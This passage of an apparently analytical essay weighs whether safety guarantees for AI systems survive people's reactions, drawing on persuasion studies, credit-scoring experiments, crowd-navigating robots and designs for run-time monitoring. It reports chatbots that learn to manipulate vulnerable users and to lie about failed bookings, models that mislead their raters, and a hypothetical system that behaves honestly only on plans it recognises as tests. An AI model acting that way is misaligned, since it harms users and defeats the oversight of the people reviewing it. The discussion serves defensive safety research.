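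*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Google's Gemini model argued for a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. It changed people's beliefs and behaviour in these experiments, but the effects differed between topics and countries, so results from one may not apply to another. How often the model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how well it succeeded, so designers can't bound a system's influence just by counting manipulative phrases in its outputs.

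Most of the effect on opinions fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of it remained after a month. In the comparison with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, by which time the experts' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation is therefore less likely to change someone's opinion lastingly, but a deployed system can talk to the same person every day.

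### Persuasion in ordinary use

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes seldom give it a chance to argue about politics. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

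Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one question as a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, and estimated that the covert arguments shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

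Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, the chatbot's covert arguments about basic income appeared in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in that group never saw one. A brief mention persuaded people much less than a sustained discussion. Participants were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to go on using it.

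This is the best evidence here that a fixed bound on people's opinions could still hold after deployment, but it applies to people who choose what to talk about. The approver in the office has to read the system's explanation of every plan, so her situation is closer to the open conversation than to the covert one. The experiment also changed only the chatbot's instructions, and an AI developer could train a chatbot to be more persuasive than that.

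Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect grew from week to week, but participants in the covert group averaged only two to three conversations about basic income over the whole period. A system that persuades more often could have a larger cumulative effect. Suppose 40 per cent of each conversation's effect remains after a month, the effect fades at a constant rate, and the effects of separate conversations add up. Monthly conversations would then eventually have about 1.7 times the effect of one conversation, and weekly conversations about 5 times. The real figures are probably lower, because opinions can't keep moving indefinitely. Still, a trial with one conversation doesn't give an upper limit on the effect of years of use.

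A small average change doesn't rule out large changes in a few people. An average of 0.05 points could mean that everyone moved by 0.05 points, or that 1 person in 40 moved by 2 points and nobody else moved. These two cases may be much alike for an election forecast, but they are very different for a limit on rare harm, and a comparison of group averages can't show which one occurred.

### Systems that learn from users' feedback

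Training can teach a system to find the few people on whom manipulation works. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to simulate the users. In one test, the simulated users talked to a chatbot about personal problems, such as the temptation to take drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2 per cent rewarded encouragement to give in. The chatbot learned to recognise those 2 per cent from details of their character and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

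Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change. In another experiment, a booking assistant learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of making the booking.

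These results come from simulated users, which limits what they show about real people. But if a system does behave this way, an ordinary trial may miss it. If 2 per cent of people are vulnerable, a trial of 100 randomly chosen people has a 13 per cent chance of including none of them. If only 1 person in 1,000 is vulnerable, the chance is about 90 per cent. A credal set based on a trial that included no vulnerable people would describe only people the system has no incentive to manipulate.

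Evidence from real users is less dramatic. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test in which a company trained versions of its chatbot to attract more of the "love" reactions that users can leave on messages. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The more weight training gave to these reactions, the more of them the chatbot received, but the version with the most weight on them also began ending conversations unnecessarily. The test shows that training can change how a large population responds to a deployed system, but a count of friendly reactions is weak evidence of whether the system harmed or misled anyone.

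### People who learn a scoring rule

Loan apps in Kenya base lending decisions partly on how applicants use their phones, which gives people a reason to change how they use them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, imitated such an app in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Nairobi. Their app recorded calls and texts and paid small weekly rewards. At the start, the researchers also discussed with participants how to change the recorded behaviour, to simulate what people would eventually discover for themselves.

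In some weeks the app paid for a single behaviour. Each extra cent per text led a person to send about 25 more texts a week, while each extra cent per person called during working hours led them to call only about 0.5 more people. A single limit on how strongly people react would have to be loose enough for texts, which would make it about 50 times too loose for calls during working hours. Designers who know which behaviours are hard to change can base the score on those, as game theorists recommend.

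In other weeks, people could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as high earners. Under its rule, making calls raised a person's score and sending texts lowered it. Participants who didn't know the rule made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts, which lowered their scores. Those who saw the rule made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. These changes varied too much between people for any one of them to be reliable on its own, but showing people the rule clearly made the scores less accurate. Across three such tasks, it raised the standard rule's typical error by 23 per cent, from $4.00 to $4.93.

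Björkegren and colleagues also built a rule that allowed for gaming, using the costs they had estimated in the single-behaviour weeks. Its error after disclosure was $4.31, which supports the claim that designers can learn about people's incentives first and use them to choose a better rule. The method was less successful at setting bounds. It had predicted errors of $4.34 for the standard rule and $3.85 for the new one, but both actual errors were higher, so neither prediction would have held as an upper limit.

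People also differed in how easily they could game the rule. Someone at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th, which in the researchers' model means they would change their behaviour 2.5 times as much for the same reward. Technical skill explained little of this difference, since people who reported advanced skills found gaming only about 10 per cent easier. Designers would therefore struggle to identify in advance who can game the rule most easily, and assuming average ease for everyone would understate how much those people can change their behaviour.

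Asking experts may help when an experiment is impossible. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond. The costs of gaming estimated from these predictions correlated at 0.75 with the measured costs but were generally too low, which means the forecasters expected more gaming than took place. An upper bound on gaming based on their predictions would therefore tend to be too high, which is safer than too low.

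The experiment dealt with small payments over a few months. In deployed lending systems, Björkegren and colleagues report, borrowers have learned which behaviour raises their credit limits. In one survey in Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for a larger loan was among the top five reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts. Velez and colleagues cite a more recent case, a *New York Times* report from July 2026 that politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them. One successful campaign could alter the answers millions of people receive, so even a few people gaming a system could have a large effect.

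### Reviewers who come to trust a system

The office example depends on whether reviewers miss more errors as they get used to an AI system, and the evidence on this is indirect. In Velez and colleagues' study, participants' average trust in the chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5, in the four weeks before the covert persuasion began. The researchers didn't test whether participants also checked the chatbot's answers less carefully.

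People seem poor at noticing false claims during a conversation. In the comparison with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. However, these people were having a discussion and had not been assigned to find mistakes. An approver with time and access to records might do much better.

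Williams and colleagues describe a study with real people that is closer to the approver's work. In it, Wen and others (2024) found that training a model on human ratings can lead it to mislead its raters on factual and coding questions. This supports the concern that reviewers may miss more errors because the system has become better at hiding them, even if their trust in it stays the same.

Measuring a gradual loss of care would take a large trial. Reviewers would need to examine about 690 faulty plans early on and another 690 later to give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90 to 85 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Few offices could run such a test on one approver, so researchers would probably have to combine results from many.

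But combining them can hide the approvers who matter most. Suppose 98 out of 100 approvers keep catching 90 per cent of unsafe plans, while two stop reading altogether. The average catch rate falls by 1.8 points to 88.2 per cent, which is within the 2-point fall that the earlier example allowed for. But on days when one of those two is working, every unsafe plan gets through. If 1 plan in 100 is unsafe, that is 10 in every 1,000 plans instead of 1. The average over all offices therefore can't provide a guarantee for each office, because that guarantee has to cover the office's own approver.

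### Gradual and sudden reactions

Recalculating a bound in small steps works only if a small change in the system causes a limited change in people's behaviour. Some results support this. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* that a linear formula could describe how drivers in a simulator accelerated in response to an automated car. The responses differed significantly depending on whether the car yielded, refused to yield or adapted to the driver. In the petition experiments, eight quite different persuasion methods raised the signing rate by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, so the choice of method made only a moderate difference. The "love" reactions on the deployed chatbot also increased in step with the strength of the training.

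These results describe populations or fitted averages, which can change smoothly even when each person reacts abruptly. Suppose each pedestrian steps out only if the car is slower than their own threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 10 and 30 kilometres an hour. Slowing the car by 1 kilometre an hour within that range then leads another 5 per cent of all pedestrians to step out. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's sensitivity limit could hold here because it applies to the distribution of behaviour, but the limit in Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' safety-radius method could not, because it applies to each pedestrian's path.

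Even the average response can jump when people learn something new. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes a field experiment in which drivers following an automated vehicle behaved differently only when they could see that it was automated. Painting a logo on the car could therefore change how people drive near it, even if its speed and steering stayed the same. A method that compares two policies only by the car's movements would find no difference. Similarly, the Kenyan participants' average response reversed direction when they saw the scoring rule, although the rule itself hadn't changed.

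Such information can spread quickly and is hard to take back. Björkegren and colleagues warn that once a few people know a consequential scoring rule, it can leak to the whole market. ChatGPT users found ways round its safety measures within a day. At the crossing, if a video of someone stopping the car became popular, the whole neighbourhood could learn in a weekend what would otherwise have taken months. If the car passes 1,000 times a day and the designers remeasure the bound once a month, they might not discover the change for 30,000 passes. At the higher risk of 8 in 10,000, that would mean an expected 24 collisions, when the guarantee allowed at most 3.

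## Whether a bound wide enough to hold is still useful

Designers could guard against sudden changes like this by choosing a credal set wide enough to cover any reaction. The guarantee would then hold, but the only policy that satisfied it might do very little. Robotics researchers had this problem when they tried to send robots through crowds.

### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a robot that plans its route by predicting where each person nearby might go. Once the crowd is dense enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though people walk through the same crowd without much trouble.

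Predicting each person's movement more accurately isn't enough to solve the problem, as Trautman (2013) showed in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. Many researchers tried this because uncertainty seemed the likely cause. The further ahead the robot looks, the larger the area in which each person might be, and these areas soon fill the room. But suppose the planner knows everyone's exact path and treats the paths as fixed obstacles. In a room of fixed size, each extra person still takes up some of the free space, so the best remaining route keeps getting worse, and uncertainty only adds to the occupied space.

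Suppose two people walk side by side down a corridor 2.4 metres wide. Together they take up 1.5 metres, which leaves 0.45 metres on each side. The robot needs 0.8 metres, so it has no route, even if it predicts perfectly how they would walk in its absence. But if they see it coming and move 0.35 metres to one side, it can pass.

Trautman considered two ways for a planner to include this cooperation. It could assume that everyone gives way to whatever route the robot picks, but he warned that this would make the robot overaggressive and potentially dangerous. He preferred to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd, in which everyone adjusts a little to everyone else. If someone doesn't make room as the robot approaches, the observations outweigh the expectation of cooperation and the robot goes around them.

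*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) tested this over 488 runs in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. An operator stopped the robot, and the run was counted as unsafe, if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe in 63 per cent of 126 runs, and the cooperative planner in 19 per cent of 108. A third planner, which moved only when it judged the way ahead clear, was always safe but made no progress above 0.55 people per square metre.

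The planner that ignored cooperation looked for space along the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid hitting things, so overcaution was a safety problem as well as a nuisance. But an emergency-stop rate of 19 per cent is far from a guarantee, even though these stops were not collisions. An operator also stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved.

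Later work supports this explanation of freezing more than it supports the proposed fix. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats that perfect prediction of individuals doesn't prevent freezing, and *Frozone* (2020) acknowledges that freezing is hard to avoid completely above a certain density unless people cooperate. In a laboratory study, *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) found that a robot with an advanced prediction model moved no more safely or efficiently than one that assumed people would keep walking at the same velocity.

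People also cooperate less than some planners assume. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 participants build towers of blocks in pairs while a robot moved among them in a space 3.5 metres square. They scored how much each party did to avoid collisions, with negative scores for moving towards a collision. In Michigan, the robot averaged 0.03 and the people −0.04. In Toulouse, where the robot weighed about nine times as much, it averaged 0.18 and the people 0.02. The two planners that allowed for cooperation brought no clear gain in productivity. People and robot together got more done when the robot ignored people. That was tolerable at 0.3 metres per second but wouldn't be for a car. *TASC* (2026) likewise reports that a standard avoidance method fails because real pedestrians don't reliably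 behave as it assumes.

Leaving out people's reactions can make a set too narrow, as it did at the crossing, where the set was based on the old policy. It can also make a set too wide. A fixed set for the corridor has to include people who walk straight ahead, because they do so when the robot hangs back. A worst-case planner then assumes they will also walk straight ahead when the robot approaches. The set is too wide for a policy of approaching, since it includes behaviour that occurs only when the robot hangs back.

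A policy-indexed set can correct both errors, but wrongly expecting people to cooperate is more dangerous because it may injure someone, whereas wrongly expecting them to be careless loses time. Designers should therefore require stronger evidence to narrow a set than to widen it. They are tempted to do the opposite when a robot is stuck. Huang and colleagues plan to adapt the permitted failure probability when their method finds no feasible route. This may get the robot moving, but raising that probability would weaken the guarantee.

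### What the widest bound costs

A very wide bound is more practical in some settings than in others. Suppose the probability that the car hits someone who steps out is 0.002 at 30 kilometres an hour and falls with the square of the speed. The car can then drive at 30 and keep the risk per pass to 1 in 10,000 if people step out at no more than 5 per cent of passes, and it covers a 50-metre stretch in 6 seconds. If the bound is 40 per cent, the car has to slow to about 11 kilometres an hour and takes 17 seconds, and if the bound is 100 per cent, it has to slow to about 7 and takes 27 seconds.

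Designers can use the last of these bounds without a theory of how often people react, and it delays the car by only 10 seconds more than an accurate forecast of 40 per cent would. They do have to assume that people don't step out later than before, which would leave the car less room to stop. On a short stretch of road, designers might well accept the delay.

In the office, the widest bound assumes that the approver catches nothing. The guarantee is then 10 unsafe plans in 1,000, the same as without her. To get back to 1 in 1,000, the developers would have to make the system itself produce a tenth as many unsafe plans. Whether a wide bound is useful depends on whether the system can still do its job safely when people behave as badly as the bound allows.

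### The four responses compared

The table applies each response to both examples, using the invented figures from earlier sections. The guarantees cover collisions per pass for the crossing and unsafe plans that get approved for the office.

| Response | Example | What it must assume | What it guarantees | What it costs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian planning | Crossing | Some hypothesis has the right range for each driving style | Low regret over many passes, but no cap on collisions | Collisions while the car learns | Adaptation beyond the true hypothesis's range |
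| | Approver | The model includes her level of care and how fast it can fall | At most 3.6 in 1,000 after 100 plans | Caution even if she stays careful | Persuasion that makes her care fall faster |
| Game theory | Crossing | Designers know how much people dislike waiting and, roughly, being hit | At most 9 in 10,000 | A survey, and a slower car to reach 1 in 10,000 | Gaming by people who enjoy stopping cars |
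| | Approver | Her beliefs and wants stay in a known range | Careful reading if at least 6 plans in 1,000 contain something she gains by catching | Time spent on faulty test plans | Persuasion that changes what she believes or wants |
| Recalculation | Crossing | Each of ten changes adds at most 0.04 to the probability of stepping out | At most 5.4 in 10,000 at the last change, if people react half as strongly as allowed | New measurements before every change | Sudden adaptation, as after a popular video |
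| | Approver | An update adds at most 5 points to the percentage she misses | At most 1.5 in 1,000 | Test plans after every update | Persuasion by a new kind of explanation |
| Limited influence | Crossing | The car drives so much like a human that habits don't change | At most 1 in 10,000 | Giving up the style that always yields | Adaptation to any difference people notice |
| | Approver | No policy lowers her catch rate by more than 2 points | At most 1.2 in 1,000 | Honest explanations that would help her | Adaptation as trust grows, or a channel nobody listed |

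The lower figures mostly reflect stronger assumptions, so they don't show which response is safest. For example, the guarantee of 1 in 10,000 doesn't hold if the car's driving can't be made to pass for a human's. The last column is more informative, and it gives a reason to combine responses. Persuasion defeats three of the four responses in the office, while the fourth is vulnerable to growing trust, which designers can measure as it develops.

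### Combined designs

Recalculation lacked a way to measure how much two versions of a persuasive system differ, and limits on influence can supply one. For example, if the system may attach only one of eight standard messages to each plan, developers can list every difference in wording between two versions and limit how many plans carry a new wording.

Suppose a separate program attaches the new wording to a random 5 per cent of plans. Even if the approver misses every unsafe plan with that wording, she misses 10 per cent of the other unsafe plans, so her overall miss rate is at most 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 14.5 per cent. If 1 plan in 100 is unsafe, at most 1.45 plans in 1,000 will be both unsafe and approved. This is slightly lower than the 1.5 in the table, and the developers no longer have to guess how persuasive the new wording is. They can measure her catch rate on test plans with that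 wording before using it more widely.

The calculation assumes that the new wording doesn't change how she reads the other plans. This is plausible for a short standard message, but not for a page of free text that might convince her to stop checking. The limit on messages and the gradual release therefore depend on each other.

Game theory can also help recalculation by justifying the limit on each step. Suppose the ten changes at the crossing lower the risk that pedestrians expect from 0.02 to 0.002 in equal steps. If being hit is as bad as losing 1,000 units, each change lowers by 1.8 units the loss from waiting at which people step out. A survey might show that no 1.8-unit band of these losses contains more than 4 per cent of passes, which would support the limit of 0.04. Measurements after each change would reveal people whom the survey missed, such as the teenager who steps out for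 fun. The same survey could supply ranges for an infra-Bayesian learner, which would then have fewer hypotheses to test on real pedestrians.

The chance that a guarantee fails also depends on how designers combine its assumptions. If it needs two assumptions and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, it may fail with a probability of up to 20 per cent. If designers instead calculate a separate bound from each assumption and promise only the higher one, the promise holds as long as *either* assumption is right. It then fails with a probability of at most 10 per cent, or 1 per cent if the errors are independent. They may not be independent, since one popular video could invalidate both the survey and the limit on each step. With the figures in the table, the higher bound is 9 in 10,000, so this protection also weakens the guarantee. For a similar reason, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend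 several layers of protection, which engineers call defence in depth.

### Run-time monitoring and fallback policies

A system doesn't have to act on the widest bound all the time. It can follow an efficient policy while people's behaviour stays within a narrow set, and switch to a more cautious policy when it doesn't. ARIA called for a backup policy of this kind in its first thesis. The backup would satisfy the safety specification in a wider range of situations but perform its task less well. ARIA also proposed checking incoming data against the assumptions behind the safety proof. Ammann keeps the design in the 2026 version, where the main controller, the monitor and the backup controller would receive one certificate for their combined behaviour.

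The backup has to suit the setting. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller while the car is in use would be unsafe, so the backup must bring the car to a safe state. Stopping isn't always a suitable backup either. Trautman and colleagues noticed that people can't tell whether a motionless robot is switched off or waiting for them.

Monitoring works well at the crossing. In 20 passes, the original bound allows an average of at most 1 step-out, but about 8 are likely if the probability has risen to 0.40. A monitor that raises the alarm at 5 or more has about a 95 per cent chance of detecting the change. If the probability is still at the old limit of 0.05, the monitor will raise a false alarm in about 1 in 400 groups of 20 passes, or about once every eight days at 1,000 passes a day. Twenty passes take about half an hour, and the expected number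 of collisions in that time is 0.016, compared with 24 in the earlier example, where designers remeasured only once a month.

Detecting a slower change requires a longer count. If the probability has risen only to 0.07, few groups of 20 passes will look unusual, but a day's 1,000 passes will include about 70 step-outs when the bound allows 50 on average. The monitor should also record how late people step out, to identify the few who try to make the car react suddenly.

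The fallback could be about 7 kilometres an hour, the speed that is safe even if someone steps out at every pass. If the car needs it a tenth of the time, it covers the 50-metre stretch in about 8 seconds on average, instead of 27 for a car that always drives that slowly. But people react to the fallback as well. Residents who want the car off their street may learn that a few step-outs make it slow down. If the slower car also makes everyone else more careless, the count of step-outs may never fall far enough for normal driving to resume, and the freezing robot problem returns.

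The same approach is much slower in the office. If 1 plan in 100 is unsafe, it takes about 2,000 plans to get 20 unsafe ones. An approver whose catch rate has fallen to 60 per cent will miss about 8 of those 20, while the bound allows 2 on average. Nobody sees those misses unless someone else checks the plans she approved. If a colleague rechecks a random tenth of all plans, it takes about 20,000 plans to collect the same evidence.

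The more serious difference is that the monitor at the crossing gets its warning by counting step-outs, nearly all of which end harmlessly, while the monitor in the office counts unsafe plans that have already gone through. Test plans with known faults solve much of this problem, because nobody carries them out. If one in every 50 plans is a test, it takes only 1,000 plans to get 20 test results. But the results are valid only if neither the approver nor the AI system can tell which plans are tests. A system that recognised the tests could attach honest explanations to them and misleading ones to the other plans.

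Developers also need a safe fallback, such as a second approver or a rule that the system may carry out only plans it can reverse. A second approver who reads the same explanations as the first may be persuaded in the same way, so she should decide without reading them.

As another safeguard, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and stopping it or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. In the gradual change at the crossing, the probability starts at 0.03, moves a tenth of the way towards 0.40 each month, and passes the limit of 0.05 after about 16 days. With weekly renewals, the designers would see it at about 0.04 and then 0.048, in time to act. Weekly renewals wouldn't help with a change that spreads over a weekend.

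### The objection that society is too complex to model

Critics can object that all of this still relies on a model of society, and that no such model will ever be good enough for a guarantee. Someone must specify what a monitor counts, and a fallback needs its own set. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that the world is too complex or chaotic to model accurately even in principle, and give three replies.

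A world model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. But designers usually estimate that uncertainty under an earlier policy, as they do the allowance for model error.

Another reply, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is that if AI can become powerful enough to reliably carry out complicated plans in the world, then sufficiently accurate world models must also be possible. Many accounts of how people might lose control of AI assume that it can become that powerful. However, a system trying to manipulate an approver can try one explanation, watch what she does and try another. It needs only one explanation that works, while a guarantee has to cover all of them. Some harm also requires no planning, as when pedestrians become careless around a car that nobody designed to influence them.

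Their broadest reply is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means. This is a good answer to critics who prefer testing, because testers make the same assumption about people without writing it down.

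The reply is weaker when the system can make its own assumptions false. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. But certifying a bridge doesn't weaken its steel, and if heavier lorries start to use it, the authorities can set a weight limit. The approver may become less careful because the system has a certificate, and nobody can limit her trust in the same way. Stating the assumption that she catches 90 per cent of unsafe plans lets a regulator question it, but doesn't keep it true.

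The assumption would therefore be most useful if it listed the policies it covers, the evidence for it under each policy, and what the system will do if a monitor finds that it no longer holds. A regulator could then see that evidence from human driving gives little support for the assumption when a car always yields.

Designers can also choose specifications that depend less on people. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. In its first thesis, ARIA looked for early applications that were predictable in principle and scientifically well understood, and difficult mainly because they had many interacting parts. A proof that a synthesiser cannot make a pathogen stays valid however people feel about the machine, although they may respond by looking for another way to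 make the pathogen.
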